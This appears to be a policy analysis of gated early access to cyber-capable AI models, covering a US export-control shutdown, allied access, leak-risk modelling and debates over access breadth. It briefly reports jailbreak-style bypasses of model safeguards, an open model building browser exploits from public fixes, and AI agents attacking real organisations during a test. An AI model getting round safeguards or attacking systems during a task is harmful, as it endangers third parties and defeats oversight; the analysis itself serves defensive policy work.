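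Outsiders still don't know how the government will choose trusted partners. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) listed who gets access among the questions industry sources said were unanswered. Even the companies at the August meeting couldn't easily check the document, because they weren't allowed to photograph or scan it and had to rely on memory.

A public list of partners would show attackers whom to target, but that risk doesn't justify keeping the selection criteria secret. If the criteria were public, organisations could improve their security to qualify, and those excluded could ask why. Nolan also reports that smaller developers fear the process will favour the few large companies that helped to shape it. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to oversee frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do this work in public.

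### The June shutdown

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that ruled out mandatory licensing under its voluntary scheme, the US government used a different power, export controls, on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

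The directive barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. US law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. Anthropic had to comply at once. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

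| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Government cleared over 100 US organisations, including their foreign staff | No customers |
| 1 July | The approved US organisations, with talks about others continuing | The public |

#### Was the government right to act?

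The government had learned of a way to get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The concern was reasonable, because Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. But Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the problem was narrow and that other public models could already provide anything users gained from it. Anthropic was defending its own product, but some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw the findings, said they concerned defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

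A weakness in Fable's safeguards is also a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, who were allowed to work without many of those safeguards and so had no need to get around them. Axios reports that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. That could justify checking the recipients' security, but the government has published no evidence that any of them leaked the model.

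More than a hundred security and technology executives asked the government to reverse the decision. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised their letter, and nearly 150 people had signed it by 16 June. They argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" while foreign adversaries were catching up. *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (Nusca, 2026) lists Bruce Schneier among the signers, although he had called Anthropic's data on Glasswing fishy that same month.

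#### How much defensive work did it cost?

The shutdown comes close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one thing and researchers can compare what happened before and after. If early access helps defenders fix flaws, they should have fixed fewer flaws while they had no access.

Nobody appears to have published a measure of this. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and that the restriction would leave them less time to prepare, but gave no figures. Glasswing's later total of 129,000 verified vulnerabilities combines April to July, so it wouldn't show a dip in June.

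As a rough upper limit, the shutdown delayed about 9,000 findings. This assumes that 100 organisations found nothing for two weeks when they would otherwise have matched the pace of Glasswing's first partners, who each found about 200 serious flaws in about a month. In the simple model, two weeks without those 100 recipients would also have avoided a 1% to 9% chance of a leak, depending on which of the two illustrative leak rates is right.

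The real numbers were probably much smaller on both sides. The directive covered only the two new models, and Anthropic said access to all its others would continue, so Glasswing's members could presumably still use Mythos Preview, which they had been using since April. If so, they lost only the improvement from one version to the next, and an attacker could still have stolen their Mythos Preview logins. Few of them had used Mythos 5 for more than three days, so they hadn't had time to build much around it.

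A better test would compare how many flaws each member confirmed and fixed in the weeks before, during and after the shutdown. Anthropic and its partners probably have the records to do this.

Some of the harm outlasted the shutdown. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier for it, which also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This affects all defenders who use the public model outside the vetted programmes. Stamos and Moussouris also feared that developers would remove useful security skills from their models to avoid a similar order, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since released models with stronger security skills.

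#### How access came back

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and institutions. A source quoted in Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations* said many of them belonged to Glasswing. In the same report, John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, complained that nobody knew how the government had picked them.

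Wingrove and Metz (2026) note in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in June. Roughly half of Glasswing's participants therefore had to wait longer for the new version. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day, but only the approved US organisations had Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed access for the rest with officials.

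Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* could not establish which changes settled the Commerce Department's concerns, particularly those about foreign nationals. Anthropic did promise designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and significant computing power for testing and research. That would also ease the worry about capacity that officials raised in April.

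OpenAI accepted similar limits without a formal order. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, at the administration's request. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but wrote that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default", as quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. It worried that the best tools would not reach cyber defenders and partners in other countries. Within a month, the government had influenced who could use new models from both companies, although its official scheme was voluntary and unfinished.

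### Access for allied governments

Britain's AI Security Institute was among the first bodies outside the US to test the original Mythos, and it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But it did not receive Mythos 5.1 when it came out, according to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

The European Union waited much longer for access. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Glasswing. Pisonero Hernández explains in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure. The export controls then delayed access further. In September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 for defensive use only, without access to version 5.1.

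OpenAI was faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had been offering the EU access to its models since the spring. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led those talks for OpenAI, said in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the company wanted to help protect Europe's institutions, utilities and infrastructure.

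The EU may not have to rely on such offers in future. Since 2 August, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand access to powerful models. The Commission has not said whether this power helped ENISA get Mythos. If many governments took similar powers, developers would no longer fully control how many recipients their models had.

#### What would allied access add?

The main argument for including allies is that they run the same operating systems, browsers and network equipment as the United States. An attacker who breaks into a European supplier or a shared military network can also cause damage in America. But a Windows patch protects allies too, so they benefit from Glasswing without having access, and another scan of Windows may find little new.

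Allies can add more by examining software that nobody in the programme has looked at, such as a national health service's records system or the code that runs a country's tax office. ENISA mostly advises and coordinates, so it would have to pass its findings to people who can make repairs. If the aim is to find and fix flaws, a European company that makes power station equipment might be a better recipient. But a government agency can also test what the model can do and warn operators about it, without relying on an American company's claims.

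Allies also need to know that they can keep using the model. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that such tools help defenders only if access is "reliable and uninterrupted". The June directive came less than two weeks after Anthropic agreed to admit ENISA. A European agency that builds its defences around an American model now has to plan for suddenly losing it, and may therefore spend money on a weaker model that it can run itself.

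#### How much risk would allies add?

Shared software also makes a leak in an allied country more dangerous. An intruder who steals details of an unfixed Windows flaw from a European agency can use the flaw against American targets too.

The added risk depends on how secure the agencies are and how they get access. Suppose a programme has 200 recipients with a leak rate of 0.02% a month each, and adds one agency from each of the EU's 27 member states:

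| Arrangement | Chance of a leak within 6 months |
|---|---|
| 200 recipients and no EU agencies | 21% |
| 27 agencies added, each as careful as the others (0.02% a month) | 24% |
| 27 agencies added, each ten times as likely to leak (0.2% a month) | 43% |
| One shared EU platform added (0.2% a month) | 22% |

The EU is already planning something like the shared platform. Techzine reports that the Commission expects to have a secure platform for testing advanced models by the end of 2026. Like any shared centre, it would be a bigger target for attackers.

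Even trusted allies can have accidents. In July, AI agents attacked real organisations during a test that Britain's AI Security Institute was running, and the institute has much more experience with such models than most agencies.

Governments can sometimes share findings instead of the model. The US briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency on the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December, and the agency could confirm them and advise British organisations. This gives an ally the warning it needs about one problem without adding logins to the model, but the ally learns only what Washington decides to share.

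### Is nationality a good test of trust?

Nationality carries some information about leak risk. A government can pressure its citizens abroad, for example by threatening their relatives at home, and an employer may find it hard to check someone's background in another country. For similar reasons, governments commonly require citizenship for secret work.

But the June directive applied to every foreign national, so it treated a British engineer at Anthropic like an employee of a Chinese state company. Suppose a fifth of a model's users are foreign nationals, and they are no more likely to leak it than their colleagues. Barring them would reduce the risk by a fifth, but so would removing any other fifth of the users. The rule improves security more than removing the same number of other users only to the extent that foreign nationals are riskier, and the government has published no evidence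 of how much riskier they are.

It also does nothing about theft, because an intruder with a citizen's stolen password looks like a citizen to the developer. Gloster warned that a blunt restriction could "push workarounds into less transparent channels". If half of a security team loses access, those members may ask colleagues to run requests for them, and the developer's logs would no longer show who is using the model.

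Security teams would also find such a rule hard to follow, because many include people from several countries. Greenberg Traurig points out that checking who logs in wouldn't be enough. A company might also have to trace every internal tool and automated agent that sends requests to the model, and find out which foreign employees can use them.

The government soon stopped applying the test to approved organisations, so access then depended on whether it trusted the employer. Lutnick's letter of 26 June listed these organisations in an annex, and the wording in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* extends the permission to "their foreign national employees". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic's foreign staff were also exempt.

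That is a better test, because an employer can check its staff, control their devices and dismiss people who break the rules. The country where an organisation is based still matters, which is why Microsoft limits early warnings in countries where the law requires vulnerabilities to be reported to the state. A company can check for that duty by reading the law, and a Chinese engineer employed in Seattle doesn't put Microsoft's partners under it.

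## How wide should the circle be?

Each recipient can add protection but also adds a chance that a leak ends the defenders' head start early. A simple model combines the two effects into one score. Its numbers are illustrative, but it shows what a developer would need to know to choose between, say, 50 and 200 recipients.

### Combining protection and leak risk

Suppose n recipients provide a fraction 1 − exp(−n/50) of the maximum possible protection. This formula assumes diminishing returns, so the first 50 recipients provide 63% of the maximum and the first 200 provide 98%. The 50 in the formula is a guess, because the published results don't show how quickly the benefit of extra recipients falls.

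The score is this rate multiplied by the expected window, which gets shorter as the programme grows. With a leak rate of h per recipient per month, and T months until rivals catch up, it is:

(1 − exp(−n/50)) × (1 − exp(−hnT)) / (hn)

The result is in months of full protection.

| Months until rivals catch up | Leak rate per recipient | Score with 50 recipients | Score with 200 recipients | Best number of recipients |
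|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2% a month | 2.85 | 2.23 | About 80 |
| 6 | 0.02% a month | 3.68 | 5.24 | About 180 |
| 2 | 0.2% a month | 1.15 | 1.35 | About 125 |

In the first row, 200 recipients provide far more protection each month than 50 do, but their expected window is only half as long. In the second row, leaks are rare enough that the extra protection outweighs the added leak risk. In the third, leaks are as likely as in the first, but rivals will end the head start in two months anyway, so a leak can't shorten it by much. The right number of recipients therefore depends on the leak rate and on how soon the capability would spread without a leak.

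A developer doesn't have to hit the best number exactly. In the first row, any number from 60 to 110 scores within 4% of the best. Choosing between 50 and 200 matters more, and changing any one of four assumptions by enough would reverse the first row's result:

| Assumption | Value in the first row | 200 recipients beat 50 if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate per recipient | 0.2% a month | Below about 0.11% |
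| Time until rivals catch up | 6 months | Below about 3.4 months |
| Share of the remaining benefit that a leak destroys | 100% | Below about 77% |
| Number of recipients that provide 63% of the maximum protection | 50 | Above about 81 |

Known and suspected leaks from Microsoft's programme for sharing vulnerabilities suggest a leak rate of 0.008% to 0.015%, well below the first threshold. The exposed secrets Grimes studied give a range of 0.003% to 0.2%, which includes that threshold.

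The third threshold may matter most. The Mythos Preview leak gave a few hobbyists access for about two weeks, and it probably cut defenders' remaining head start by far less than 77%. Someone who published the weights could destroy nearly all of that head start, but recipients who use the model through an API add little to that risk.

#### What the model leaves out

The score counts no benefit after a leak, even though flaws that defenders have fixed stay fixed and defenders can keep using the model. This omission makes large programmes look worse than they are. But an intruder can also attack people using flaws the model finds, and that harm could exceed the value of the lost head start, which would favour a smaller programme.

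The model also treats recipients as interchangeable. The maker of an operating system can protect a billion people with one patch, so a well-chosen group of 50 could provide much more than 63% of the possible protection. Order also matters, because software makers have to write patches before hospitals can install them, and a patch that comes out just before the window closes may reach most machines too late.

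### When is one more recipient worth admitting?

Because the score is one quantity multiplied by another, a new recipient raises it only if the percentage gain in protection is larger than the percentage loss in the expected window. In symbols, the developer should admit another recipient if:

1 / (50 × (exp(n/50) − 1)) > 1/n − hT / (exp(hnT) − 1)

The left side is the gain and the right side is the loss. When the total risk is low, the right side is close to hT/2.

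With a six-month window and a leak rate of 0.2%, the 51st recipient adds 1.2% to protection and shortens the expected window by 0.5%, so it is worth admitting. The 201st adds only 0.04% to protection and shortens the window by 0.4%. The gain in protection equals the loss of window at about 80 recipients.

The same comparison works for an unusually careless applicant. Suppose 50 careful recipients each have a leak rate of 0.02%, and an organisation with a rate of 2% wants to join. Admitting it would shorten the expected window from 5.8 months to 5.5, so it would have to raise protection by about 6% to be worth including, five times what a typical 51st recipient adds. A company whose software runs most of a country's power stations might add that much, but a single hospital almost certainly wouldn't.

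#### Why admit recipients in stages?

If a developer can add recipients later, it can reconsider each month. Over the next month, a newcomer adds some protection and brings a chance h of losing all the benefit still to come. The developer should therefore admit it if:

protection added per month > h × remaining benefit

Restricting access brings less benefit as rivals get closer to matching the model, because a leak would then do less harm. An applicant who is too risky to admit in the first month may therefore be worth admitting in the fifth.

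With a constant leak rate of 0.2%, a programme with 50 recipients for four months and 200 for the last two scores 2.99, higher than keeping 50 throughout (2.85) or 200 throughout (2.23). But most of the benefit comes from choosing a sensible size at the start. Admitting 80 at once scores 3.08, and the best possible schedule reaches only about 3.16.

Stages help much more if the developer uses the time to improve security. Suppose better logins and monitoring cut the leak rate from 0.2% to 0.02% after two months:

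| Schedule | Score |
|---|---|
| 200 recipients from the start | 2.98 |
| 50 recipients throughout | 3.18 |
| Best single intake (about 95 recipients) | 3.66 |
| 50 recipients for two months, then 200 | 4.12 |

This is close to what happened in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their login rules months after they started admitting defenders. But if the programme was secure from the start, with a leak rate of 0.02%, delaying 150 of the 200 recipients by two months lowers the score from 5.24 to 4.81.

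Every new model also starts a new window, so a developer may want to narrow access again and then widen it. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber first to a select group within its Daybreak Red tier. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to extend access to the whole tier.

### How long until open models catch up?

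Researchers usually measure the lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, by finding an older closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates that leading open models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open model at the time, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program.

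The longer estimate comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and a model can stall in them through poor long-term planning as well as poor hacking. The simulated networks also have no active defenders.

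Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives an estimate from the research group Epoch AI for the next version, GLM-5.3. The lag in general ability may now be shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put one new open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only 93 days behind in December, and another, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind.

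These differences are large enough to change the model's result. At a leak rate of 0.2%, 50 recipients are better than 200 if the window is four to seven months, but 200 are better if it is 93 days. At a leak rate of 0.02%, 200 are better in either case.

#### Did the lag hold for Mythos Preview?

AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jump in cyber skills that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Results from Kimi K3 in July suggested that this might take a while. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest closed models.

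GLM-5.3 followed in August. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) said that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests.

By that account, the window for Mythos Preview lasted about five months. Epoch AI's estimate implies that GLM-5.3 was still somewhat behind Mythos Preview, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in drawing attention to a rival's weak safeguards. But an attacker only needs a model that can build a working attack, even if it doesn't match Mythos Preview in every respect.

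The window may have been even shorter against attackers who can get around safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. From then on, keeping similar skills from attackers depended partly on GPT-5.5's safeguards.

Even Zhipu gave defenders a brief head start, holding back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In the simple model, a window this short strongly favours admitting many recipients, because a leak could take away very little time. But two weeks is also too short for much repair work, because open-source maintainers take about that long on average to patch one serious bug that Anthropic reports.

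#### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June, cybersecurity leaders from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned organisations to prepare quickly. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says that frontier models will transform both attack and defence, and "the timeline is not years, it is months".

CyberScoop took this to mean that advanced hacking abilities would be widely available within the year, despite developers' efforts to restrict them. But the statement gives no date for when restricted abilities will spread, and it cites no secret evidence.

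Its practical advice fits a short window, though. It recommends that leaders patch faster, replace unsupported systems, disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online and use AI in their own defence. Most of this doesn't require a restricted model. An organisation that waits for admission to an early-access programme before starting could waste much of the time the programme was meant to give it.

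### Where supporters of narrow and wide access disagree

People who disagree about access often share the goal of helping defenders more than attackers. They mostly disagree about the quantities in the model: how likely a leak is, how much harm it would do, how soon attackers will catch up anyway, and how much security later recipients would add.

#### The case for a small circle

Anthropic argued in April that Glasswing's partners run systems that make up "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface". If so, a few dozen recipients can protect most people, and admitting hundreds more adds risk for little gain. Anthropic also thought the consequences could be severe if the same AI abilities reached people who wouldn't use them safely.

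This case holds only if a leak would be very harmful. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert disputed this in early October, arguing that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. Lambert expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. As evidence, Lambert cited GLM-5.3, which anyone had been able to download for over a month without much visible harm.

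The PHP flaws and a wave of other serious disclosures followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely defends the argument but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive changes the software industry faces.

GLM-5.3 is also a poor test of what a leak in April would have done, because Glasswing's members had been finding and fixing flaws for months before GLM-5.3 came out. If little happened after its release, their head start may be one reason.

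A better reply to the small-circle case is that extra time helps only if defenders can use it. By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In October, Anthropic wrote that Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. If the people who write and install patches are already working at full capacity, a larger programme may help them more than another month of secrecy would, depending on whether the new members bring engineers or only more bug reports.

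#### OpenAI's case for broad access in levels

OpenAI wants to make defensive tools as widely available as possible, with stronger checks for more permissive versions. It also thinks it learns most about risks and safeguards by releasing models carefully and improving them as people use them.

In the model, giving defenders different levels of access reduces the damage from most leaks. If a leak from a basic account does a hundredth as much damage as a leak from a full one, 1,500 basic accounts add about as much risk as 15 full accounts. A developer could then help thousands of defenders with about the same risk as a small programme.

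Tiered access works only if the lower tiers hold back what attackers want most. Finding vulnerabilities is useful for both attack and defence, so a basic account that is very helpful to defenders will also be useful to attackers.

In practice, OpenAI partly agrees, since it also limits its most dangerous model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group. It wrote in April that models trained to be more permissive need more restrictive deployment, and GPT-6 Cyber's abilities show why. By OpenAI's account, the model built working exploits for 948 known Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rates its cyber skills as "critical", one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber's rating. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree mainly about how much to offer everyone else, and Anthropic has offered three access levels of its own since October.

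#### Saxe's case against restriction

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restricting access to AI models makes people less safe. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. In his view, defenders also have more to gain from AI, because a skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means.

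Attackers can use open models that are only a few months behind closed ones, strip out the safety training and work unobserved. Saxe expects them to avoid relying on closed models, where a developer can watch and block them. If so, restricting closed models would mostly restrict defenders. Saxe would make closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. Saxe would also have US companies release stronger open models, so that infrastructure in the United States and other democracies doesn't come to depend on Chinese ones.

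The argument holds only if attackers lose little by using open models. But open models lag closed ones by a few months, which is the head start early access is meant to give defenders. That lag matters unless defenders can do little in that time. Some attackers also use closed models. Monitoring didn't deter the criminals linked to ShinyHunters, who used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks.

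Saxe also assumes that defenders will put new tools to use quickly. An experiment by Epoch AI shows how hard that can be even for a well-run project. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so fixes are often visible before users receive them. This delay is called the "patch gap". In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the public information available when each new Firefox version came out and up to 48 hours to produce a working exploit.

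GLM-5.3 broke into all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each, it built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours, but the researchers had spent more than $100,000 to get to that point. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed.

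The result supports Saxe's claim that attackers already have powerful open models. But it also shows that defenders can lose to attackers even after finding a flaw and writing the fix, because the fix takes days to reach users. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side gains more overall. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster.

Saxe wrote in July that AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack more efficient and had not caused a sudden crisis. October's events make that less reassuring, although known break-ins through the PHP flaws were still few. Saxe's practical priorities hold up better. They include removing login pages needlessly exposed to the internet, requiring a second proof of identity and replacing old software, all of which would help however many defenders get early access.

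#### Baloo's objection about rich and poor organisations

Jaya Baloo, the chief operating and security officer of the security firm Aisle, accepts that gating can raise attackers' costs and reduce the number of people able to use a new technique quickly. But in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Baloo argues that it slows defenders more than attackers, as US export controls on cryptography did in the 1990s. Attackers can ignore budgets and purchasing rules, while security teams are always short of time, people and tools.

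Baloo thinks restricting access to a model mainly burdens small organisations. A large company without access can hire more people, but a small company or public body can't, so it has more to gain from a model that makes up for missing skills. Excluding small organisations widens an existing gap, and this can affect everyone if a small team maintains software that others rely on.

Aisle has a commercial interest here, since it claims its own system outperforms Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But the objection depends on small organisations being able to turn access into protection, not on that claim.

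The hospitals and utilities that Ee and Kraprayoon describe often lack the staff to use a model safely, so a supplier's patch may help them more than access to the model would.

That doesn't answer Baloo's point for small teams that do have the skills, such as specialist testing firms and open-source maintainers. Money and size are poor measures of what such a team could contribute. A developer that selects by size will miss some of the recipients who would improve security most for each login granted, so it should ask applicants what they can fix and who depends on it.

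### Should developers choose?

The score measures total protection, regardless of who receives it. Two programmes with the same score could leave very different people exposed, and a developer that tried only to maximise the score might never help a rural hospital. Ee and Kraprayoon note that Glasswing's first group was heavily weighted towards large US firms, although much of the software and equipment the world depends on comes from elsewhere.

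Leaving organisations out of the programme can also harm them directly. When a recipient publishes a fix, attackers can study it and target anyone who hasn't installed it yet. The programme's work may therefore expose organisations outside it to new attacks, and those with few staff are usually the slowest to update. Flaws should still be fixed, but a programme that produces thousands of fixes should also help people install them.

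The second objection is about market power. A security company with early access can improve its products before its competitors, which may win it customers. The developer, which also sells its models, could favour good customers or keep out firms that compete with it. Outsiders would find this hard to detect in Glasswing, because Anthropic has not named most of the project's members.

Baloo warns security chiefs that relying on a handful of AI companies is a risk, as Glasswing's members found in June when Mythos 5 became unavailable overnight. Organisations without access may turn instead to open models, often Chinese ones, which is the outcome Saxe most wants to avoid.

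Public rules would help with both fairness and market power. The clear criteria and automated checks that OpenAI favours would leave less room for favouritism. The linux-distros mailing list goes further, with each application to join discussed in public. A developer could also admit competing security vendors on the same day, so that none gains an advantage by getting access first.

Another option is to let somebody other than the developer choose who gets access. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from the private and public sectors might eventually be best suited to this kind of work. Such a body would have less reason to favour any company's customers. But it would need to know enough about the technology to judge applicants, and to decide quickly enough for a window of a few months. It would also need to be more open than the US government,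 which has not published how it will choose trusted partners under its scheme.
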